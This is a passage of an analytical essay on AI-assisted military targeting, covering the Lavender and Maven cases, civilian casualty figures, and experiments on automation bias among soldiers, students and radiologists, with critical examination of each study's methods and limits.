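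Cox, who spent the last seven of 22 years in the American military as a lawyer, objected to Elliott's article in a comment beneath it. Cox had reviewed thousands of targets and wrote that raising concerns had several times prevented strikes that would undoubtedly have killed civilians, which is useful testimony that legal review can work. However, Cox also argued that no army can have a lawyer review every target in large-scale combat, and that failing to do so does not indicate a permissive culture. This is a fair reply to Elliott's calculation about lawyers, but it does not answer the claim that analysts stopped looking at the evidence, because someone has to check the facts whether or not a lawyer is available.

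Cox also complained that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily. The sources' agreement with one another is some evidence for their account. In +972 Magazine's podcast interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources and often four or five. He says some of the soldiers who talk to him feel guilty, while others see nothing wrong with what they did. The second group makes the Lavender account more credible, since an officer who approves of short reviews has no obvious motive to invent them.

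Some of these details are better supported than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000 people, and two described the limits on civilian deaths. The 20-second figure appears to be one officer's estimate of his own habits, although it is often quoted as an average for the whole army. Sylvia notes that targeting procedures are believed to have differed between commanders and between parts of Gaza, and that outsiders cannot verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The accounts of six officers can establish that reviews of this kind took place, but not how common they were across the army or how long they continued.

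Elliott thinks the IDF accurately describes what it designed the tools to do, and the officers accurately describe how the tools were used under the shock of 7 October, when a tool for organising intelligence became a tool for approving targets. This explains why the IDF can point to sound procedures that its officers remember ignoring. But it cannot settle whether the army authorised the shorter reviews. The IDF says its directives required an independent examination throughout, whereas the officers say the single check was the protocol.

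### Decisions that commanders made before any review

If the officers are right that this was the protocol, the main problem was the commanders' decisions rather than hurried analysts. Commanders had already decided to target every junior militant, attack them at home, accept a set number of civilian deaths and require only one check. They also controlled the score at which a person became a target. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that when the definition of a Hamas operative widened, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

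An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 90 percent of them are militants, so the list includes 2,000 civilians. Commanders then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people who resemble militants less closely, of whom 70 percent are militants. This adds 5,100 civilians and raises the error rate for the whole list from 10 to 19 percent, even though analysts work at the same pace as before.

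Sylvia similarly calls the choice of threshold arguably the point where human involvement matters most, and blames failures of accuracy "solely on human choices". Abraham also says he set out to show that the results came from army policy rather than individual soldiers' mistakes. On this view, automation bias is only part of the explanation. An officer ordered to accept a listing is following orders, whatever he thinks of the machine, so training him to be more sceptical would change little.

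The threshold can't explain every mistake, though. When a militant gives his phone to his brother, the phone's history may still earn a high score, and raising the threshold would not remove the brother from the list. Somebody would have to notice that the wrong man was speaking. If B. is right that such cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes, the cursory review did a great deal of damage by itself. But the officers trace both the review and the threshold to decisions made above them, so on their evidence commanders were largely responsible for the haste.

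### The attack at Barisha

By then, the American military had been using AI to find targets for several years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that the casualty monitor Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026, describes an early case. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press.

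Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the car, killing Barakat's two friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

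If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly. The mistake was judging the people inside to be a threat, which a detection cannot establish. To test that judgement, someone would have needed to know where the car had come from or what its passengers had been doing, but the sensors that might have shown this were pointed at the compound. Software that detects more objects gives a commander more to verify, and at Barisha it did so when there was little surveillance to spare.

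Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. What else the commander saw and how long he had to decide are unknown. He may have checked the vehicle as well as anyone could during a raid, so the case is better evidence that verification can be hard than that he approved whatever the machine found.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

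To look for a wider effect, Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. He chose that month because Manson reports that the military introduced Maven at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia then. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the analysis and gives the main figures. The deaths per strike below are calculated from them.

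| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to just over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

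The comparison can't separate Maven's effects from those of the policy changes around it. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and weaker checks, even without new software.

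The dates make the comparison harder still. The looser rules came in about nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven includes strikes under both the old and new rules, while the period after it includes only strikes under the new ones. The two periods would probably have looked different even if Maven had made no difference.

The death counts are also somewhat uncertain. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths over its whole record of the American campaign, counting only incidents that the military has confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The two periods in the new analysis add up to 104 deaths in four years, already above that minimum, so the analysis probably includes less well-supported allegations. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths in Somalia, which is not a convincing alternative figure.

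Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. He concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures contain no such evidence, but a modest benefit would not have been visible in them, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the same rules without Maven. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures in the replies they published.

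According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who was responsible for integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. His remark suggests that officers there had less reason to fear the consequences of a mistake, but it does not show how they reviewed the software's detections.

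If researchers knew which strikes had used Maven, they could compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a February 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used". Dorsey argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

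## Whether military personnel trust machine recommendations too much or too little

The officers who described Lavender to Abraham accepted its lists while hardly checking them. Researchers who have tested soldiers and cadets mostly found the opposite. Participants hesitated over a machine's advice or ignored it, and few dropped a right answer because a machine disagreed. The experiments may have left out what matters most in war, or trust in the machine may never have been the main reason for the short reviews in Gaza.

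### Israeli personnel were warier of the machine than of human analysts

Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross ran the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. They replicated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used in military targeting, and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants judged simulated strikes using target intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* outlines the design. The team wanted to know whether participants would defer to the machine because it seemed objective, or prefer the analysts because of the machine's limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for its errors.

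Some scenarios involved much more expected harm to civilians than others. In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the data behind each recommendation. A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, went through the article and says these scenarios showed three points of source data.

In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. The difference disappeared once participants had more detailed information. According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticizes legal and ethical writers for repeating, almost as conventional wisdom, the largely untested assumption that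 people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The experiment compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, which limits what the finding shows. Suppose participants approve 80 of every 100 targets that analysts propose and 70 of every 100 that the software proposes, but only 60 of each 100 are real military targets. They trust the software less than the analysts, yet they still approve at least ten bad targets from it. We would need to know which recommendations were right to say whether participants trusted the software too much or too little. The experiment is good evidence that Israeli personnel don't defer to a machine more than to a person, but much weaker evidence that they examine its recommendations properly, since soldiers may also defer to an intelligence officer.

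The lower approval rate need not be algorithm aversion either. A soldier who approves fewer of the software's targets after hearing that it makes more errors than human analysts may be trusting it the right amount. The team planned the study after reports about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, so some participants probably knew about the controversy and were wary.

The disappearing gap is also hard to interpret. The article's abstract links the added information to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. But three extra facts can make a bad target look as well supported as a good one, and explanations may make people more comfortable without helping them catch errors.

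According to the same reader's summary, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and people with conservative politics. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. This finding supports his worry about the soldier, but if that soldier also approves the machine's targets, the desire for revenge still affects the result.

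### The aircraft test at West Point

The second large experiment had a known right answer in every round, so researchers could tell when trust in the machine was justified. Its design comes from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification because fairly junior military personnel would do it, and because they saw no reason why soldiers would approach it differently from anyone else.

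Horowitz and Kahn found that people's reliance on AI rose with their knowledge of it and then levelled off. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closer to relying on it appropriately. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If it holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make them more prone to automation bias than no course.

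In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

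Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and parts of the aircraft were obscured. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer or keep it. They were told that the source of the advice had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested. One of the nine experimental conditions included no advice.

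The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. Four conditions had right advice and four had wrong advice, so the algorithm was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an army would knowingly field.

Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide to the three features. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so participants could not tell by looking whether the advice was right.

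| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Accuracy in practice rounds, all participants | 77% | 52% |

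The rates of 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public are lower than the published 8.3 and 18.2 percent because they include rounds in which the advice was right, so no one could follow wrong advice. About half the advice was right, so leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rates, to about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. The published 8.3 and 18.2 percent also adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The published figures are the more suitable ones for questions about what happens when a machine is wrong.

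Even these figures understate the difference between cadets and the public. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If participants did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets' first answers were right about 77% of the time and the public's about 52%. In that case, roughly one in ten cadets who had the right answer gave it up after wrong advice, compared with one in three members of the public.

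### Why the 45 percent figure is misleading

Kahn and colleagues count the rounds in the fourth row of the table as algorithm aversion. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The paper says its analysis covers rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported totals are too large for that. There were 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included advice from the algorithm, so we would expect about 524 rounds with such advice. The reported total is 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. The algorithm would have disagreed with the participant in only about half of these rounds.

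The totals for rejected correct advice almost certainly include rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, the algorithm agreed, and the cadet kept that answer. Counting these rounds as rejections greatly inflates the figure. A fair measure of aversion to the algorithm would use only rounds in which the algorithm was right and the cadet's first answer was wrong.

The advice would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. They kept their first answer in 229 of these and changed it in around 30. If they were as accurate as in practice, about 60 of their first answers in these rounds were wrong, so they would have accepted advice that could help them about half the time. This estimate is rough, and a small difference in the number of rounds with right advice would change it considerably. It suggests that the cadets were reluctant to accept advice, but in far fewer than 45 percent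 of all rounds. The near-identical percentages for the two groups also don't show that they were equally averse to advice, because the public made more first mistakes that good advice could have corrected.

### Why the cadets did better

Cadets knew more about AI than the public did. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the earlier survey. A larger share of cadets than of the public thought AI had many beneficial uses, but a larger share also thought it dangerous. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 27 percentage points, whereas more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 points.

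Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the result, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Part of their analysis counts against a simple version of that explanation. In the 870 rounds with wrong advice that they examined statistically, belonging to the West Point group predicted whether a participant would follow the advice, but knowledge of AI and opinion of it did not.

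The cadets differed from the public in several other ways. They all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. They had a professional reason to take an aircraft-identification task seriously. They also took the test three years later, after chatbots had given millions of people practice at spotting confidently worded mistakes. Participants' experience of AI had therefore changed, although Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap in time matters little because the aircraft task did not change.

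Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public scored 52 percent in practice, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a source that has supposedly been tested extensively. Some of what looks like automation bias in this group may have been a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it, although five practice rounds are only a crude measure of skill.

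The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they heard that the adviser was well tested, compared with 4.6 percent otherwise, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and it would be desirable if the description were true. But the "extensively tested" advisers in the experiment were wrong just as often as the others, so cadets who trust test results can be misled if the army exaggerates them.

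### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

A smaller Australian experiment, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, used a scenario closer to a real attack. In it, 81 trainee officers played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect soldiers on reconnaissance. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. They could fire by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those a computer-vision system produces, which could be right or wrong, and others had none.

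Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues infer that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

The object the stranger held mattered much more. In one set of clips it was either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees made far more mistakes when it was a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the stranger had a camera and posed no threat, shooting the stranger the other times.

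An accurate label could have prevented some of those mistakes. Trainees who ignore a machine avoid its errors, but they also lose its help when it detects something they have missed, as happened on the Vincennes. With 81 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The trainees could also see the evidence for themselves in the clips, unlike an officer reviewing a name on a list.

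### What senior officers say would earn their trust

Surveys of serving officers also suggest that their trust is conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The armed forces choose their generals and admirals from this group, and most of the officers surveyed were between 36 and 55. Each officer considered nine imagined cases in which the army used a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's accuracy, how much control people kept and how many civilians died, to estimate how much each affected trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

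The number of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with trust falling by 0.31 between the lowest number and the highest. The highest level of accuracy raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with control shared between the machine and a person. Officers also trusted AI more when it was under international regulation, and more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. Whether China or France had adopted the same technology made no difference.

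These officers' average trust in AI was around 0.65 in most conditions, on the favourable side of neutral. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future anyway. Another wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable, which is more than the 90 percent that the Israeli army reportedly accepted for Lavender.

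The effect of civilian deaths matches the Israeli finding that participants were most reluctant to rely on the machine when expected harm was high. This reluctance doesn't show that they judged the machine's reliability well, because a system that correctly identifies a building nine times out of ten does so whether the building next door is empty or full. An error does more harm when the building next door is full, which is a reason to check the target more carefully whether a person or a machine proposed it. Lushenko's officers also had information that a reviewer never gets, because the survey gave them the number of civilian deaths before asking how much they trusted the technology.

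An earlier finding also suggests that soldiers are reluctant to rely on machines when lives are at stake. In a 2017 article cited by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that troops trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. A survey, however, records how officers expect to act, and Lushenko acknowledges that it does not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a real crisis.

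### How war differs from these experiments

The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, whereas B. did dozens of checks a day under pressure from his superiors. No participant in the test had been awake for 20 hours or had a senior officer waiting for the answer, and there was no penalty for being slow to agree with the machine. Some participants may have been more careful because researchers were watching, as another reader of Schneier on Security suggested about the Israeli study.

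Pressure for targets tends to grow after a war begins. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks a force is nearing the end of its prepared target list, and commanders start to demand new targets. The official was speaking about wars in general, but two weeks is also roughly when the Israeli army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists. A single-session experiment in which every participant receives ten aircraft can't reproduce this growing pressure.

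The West Point algorithm's frequent errors matter at least as much. Participants received wrong advice in four or five of their ten rounds, and in the easier rounds they could see the mistake. Officers reviewing a list like Lavender's would meet far fewer errors and might never learn which names were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by the health researchers Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. By this reasoning, the West Point figures probably understate automation bias among officers who have used an accurate targeting system for a few weeks.

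The order of events also helped the cadets. They had to give an answer before they saw the algorithm's, and were then reminded of their own. This forces people to form their own judgement, which is the part of checking that automation bias tends to replace. An analyst who opens a file already labelled as a Hamas operative or a naval facility sees the system's answer first. An army could copy the West Point procedure by hiding the system's answer until the analyst has recorded one, although this would take time and would work only if the analyst had some evidence to look at.

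The easier rounds also provided unusually good evidence. Cadets could compare a wing with a picture of a wing, and most needed ten seconds or less. Checking a vehicle in a clear aerial image is similar. Checking whether a person belongs to an armed group is more like the harder rounds, which Kahn and colleagues left out because participants could not verify the advice. B. had 20 seconds, more than the cadets had, but no similar guide to compare a voice with.

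The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not see whether anyone relied on the absence of a recommendation. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the equivalent danger in a command post. Software highlights one building among many while aircraft are running low on fuel, and the commander considers only that building. The commander may assess it sceptically and still never see the options the software did not highlight. Participants in the experiment had no other options to overlook, because each round showed one aircraft and allowed two answers.

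### How the experiments and the Gaza testimony can both be right

The simplest explanation for the difference is that the Lavender officers were following instructions. Participants in the Israeli experiments could choose for themselves, whereas Abraham's sources said the army had told them to accept the lists in Gaza. Common Dreams, summarising their testimony, quotes them as saying that staff treated the machine's output "as if it were a human decision". If that is accurate, the instruction removed the distinction between human and machine decisions that had made the experimental participants cautious.

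Some senior leaders may not have known that a machine was involved. According to NZ Herald, the intelligence reports they received did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Participants in the experiments were more careful because they always knew whether an AI system or a person had supplied the intelligence, which a commander can't tell from an unlabelled report.

Armies had created this kind of problem before modern AI. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. They attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed. Testing each operator's attitude to automation would have revealed little about that practice.

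The reported limits on civilian deaths also fit this explanation. Participants in the Israeli study became most cautious about the machine when a strike was likely to kill many civilians. Two of the officers said that in Gaza the army had set the acceptable number of civilian deaths in advance. If so, commanders had already made the decision in which an individual's caution would have mattered most.

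Another possibility is that the testimony understates how long officers spent reviewing targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute what happened to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. That would make commanders responsible in a different way. But their explanation doesn't contradict B.'s account of his own 20-second checks, and the experiments can't disprove his account either, because they tested other people under easier conditions.

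Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures can call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. A useful version would run for several days and use a system that is right nine times out of ten. Only some teams would have a superior who demands more targets, and the researchers would plant known errors to see who caught them. They could then change the order from "examine the evidence" to "confirm that the target is male" and measure how much of the difference in errors caught came from the order rather than from trust in the machine. Kahn and colleagues also want to test sergeants and mid-career officers, since cadets have not yet worked under a commander in a war.

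Distrust of the machine would not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved every target from the traditional process and rejected half of those from the AI system, they would still approve more than 9,000 of the system's targets in a year. Shereshevsky worries that this could cause far more destruction even if every target is lawful, because armies have so far held back partly because they lacked targets. Officers who are more sceptical of software than of their own analysts could also let through many more of the software's mistakes than of the analysts'.

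## Whether people who consult other information catch the machine's errors

Looking at a second source catches an error only if the reviewer notices that the source contradicts the machine. A reviewer who approves a bad target may have looked only at the recommendation, stopped before reaching the item that would have refuted it, or had that item on the screen without taking it in. Each failure needs a different remedy. An order to consult other sources could help a reviewer who never does so, but not one who opens every file and misses the contradiction.

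Most experiments can't separate these failures because they record only the answers people give. The West Point researchers knew which cadets changed their answers, but not which parts of the aircraft they had looked at. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an older test with the same limitation. In a flight simulator, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of them did so, compared with 25 percent of pilots using a traditional checklist. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but some pilots may never have looked at them, and others may have looked and trusted the checklist more.

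Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following a machine without consulting easily available evidence, which they compare to negligence. In strong automation bias, which they compare to misplaced deference, people know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Neither description fits well when someone opens the evidence but doesn't take it in, and studies that record what people look at suggest that this happens often.

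### Recording what people open before they accept advice

Between 2008 and 2012, a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology developed a way to track which information people check before acting on a machine's diagnosis. Engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on and software named the cause. The student could order the repair at once or first check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for 10 seconds.

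Every fault had known symptoms, so the researchers could list in advance which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings. The computer logged every click between the alarm and the repair order, and the researchers compared the log with the list to see whether a student had opened none, some or all of the necessary readings. After a run of correct diagnoses, the software gave a wrong one that the readings plainly contradicted. The students had trained for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the software could fail and told them to check it.

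*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports one of the earlier experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two larger ones.

| Experiment | Students given the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Of those, had opened everything needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% |
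| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

In the first of the 2012 experiments, another 14 students diagnosed the same fault without software, and 13 got it right. The fault was therefore not especially hard, and the wrong advice probably caused most of the mistakes. Over the whole session, however, the software helped. Students using it diagnosed nearly all of the 18 earlier faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent for those without it. Even including the last fault, which the software misdiagnosed, they were right about 98 percent of the time. Most of the mistakes they did make were ones they would have avoided by working alone.

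Failing to look explains only some of those mistakes. On average the students opened more than 90 percent of the readings they needed, and in the first experiment those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many as those who caught it. Eleven students in that experiment opened everything and still accepted advice that the evidence refuted. Even if all 24 students who caught the error had also opened everything, that is 11 of 35 complete checks, or nearly a third. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at least five of 82, or 6 percent. The samples are small, and the rate clearly depends a great deal on the circumstances.

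Click times show that students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had when the software was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The students who missed it were still carrying out the check they had learned, but had apparently stopped thinking about the results.

To test this, Manzey and colleagues stopped the second experiment as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Six of the 11 students who accepted it had not opened all the readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the software's diagnosis, but it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the software but accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly say why.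 Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar trouble remembering the readings.

The three students may also have seen the low flow and then misremembered it, because memory can change to fit a decision someone has just made. Either way, the log would have shown a complete verification, and an army that audits its analysts by listing the files they opened would count the check as a success.

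In this laboratory, seven of 16 students followed a wrong diagnosis during the day, but unexpectedly, only one of 16 did so at night after more than 20 hours awake. The sleepy students opened more of the necessary readings, possibly because they knew they were impaired. The result is weak evidence about an exhausted targeting cell because the students had no superior hurrying them and could let their performance on side tasks decline.

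### Whether the findings hold for experts

Students in a simulator have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments, found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. According to the survey, the four that found none all tested experts on tasks like their real work, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the stronger results came from online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and were judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

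Recent studies of radiologists make this reassurance less convincing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers detected a median of 71 percent of these cancers unaided and 39 percent with the tool.

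Readers' eye movements changed much less. They fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These averages describe how readers searched the images in general, so they don't establish that readers looked at the tumours without seeing them, as the Berlin students did with their readings. A reader could skip a tumour entirely and still fix on nearly as many points per second.

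The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. Of the healthy mammograms it wrongly marked, readers cleared 39 percent with the tool and 21 percent without it. In one such case the marks carried suspicion scores of 10 and 35 percent, so the low scores may have reassured them. A false mark also gives the reader a particular spot to examine and reject, which a missed cancer does not. In targeting, an analyst may find it easier to reject a building the software has proposed than to notice that the software failed to flag a building as a school.

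AI can also direct attention usefully. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported an eye-tracking study in which AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas. This focus could explain both results, since a reader who looks mainly at marked areas will do better when the marks are right and worse when the tumour is somewhere else.

Long experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in 2026, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions and then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were presented as AI output but did not come from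 an AI, and they were wrong far more often than a good product would be. The test therefore shows how readers respond to bad advice, but not how often they would get it in a clinic.

Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's answer may help less than the West Point results suggest. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the AI's answer first followed it in 65 of 180 cases where it was wrong. When they gave their own reading first, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they give little reason to think that recording an answer first is enough to stop people from switching to a wrong one. Radiologists interpreting a faint shadow may have been less sure of their answers than cadets comparing a wing with a picture.

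These studies confirm that experts follow wrong advice they could have detected, but they have not reproduced the Berlin finding that people open the refuting evidence and fail to register it. Reproducing it would require recording what each person examined and then testing what they remembered. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) extends the recording step to everyday chatbot use, using a browser extension to log which sources people visited to check a chatbot's answers, how often they visited them, and whether those sources were themselves AI tools. A similar log in a targeting system would be far more informative than a ticked box marked "reviewed", particularly if someone occasionally asked the analyst what the sources contained.

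### When a recommendation is hard to check

Automation bias also occurs in people with only one task, such as reading a scan or a heart trace, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of a review by Lyell and Coiera. The review challenged researchers' long-held assumption that the bias arises when other tasks compete for attention, as they did for the Berlin students. Lyell and Coiera proposed that errors depend largely on verification complexity, which is how much a person must find, hold in mind and combine to tell whether the machine is right.

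The click logs support part of this idea. Students opened 97.6 percent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required two, and 93.1 percent when it required three or four. For the hardest faults, which also required adjusting the system and watching how it responded, they completed 91.1 percent of the steps. Most of the steps they skipped were these adjustments, and the students who skipped them most were using software that carried out repairs automatically.

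The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. In an electronic prescribing experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked prescriptions less when software issued safety alerts. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors.

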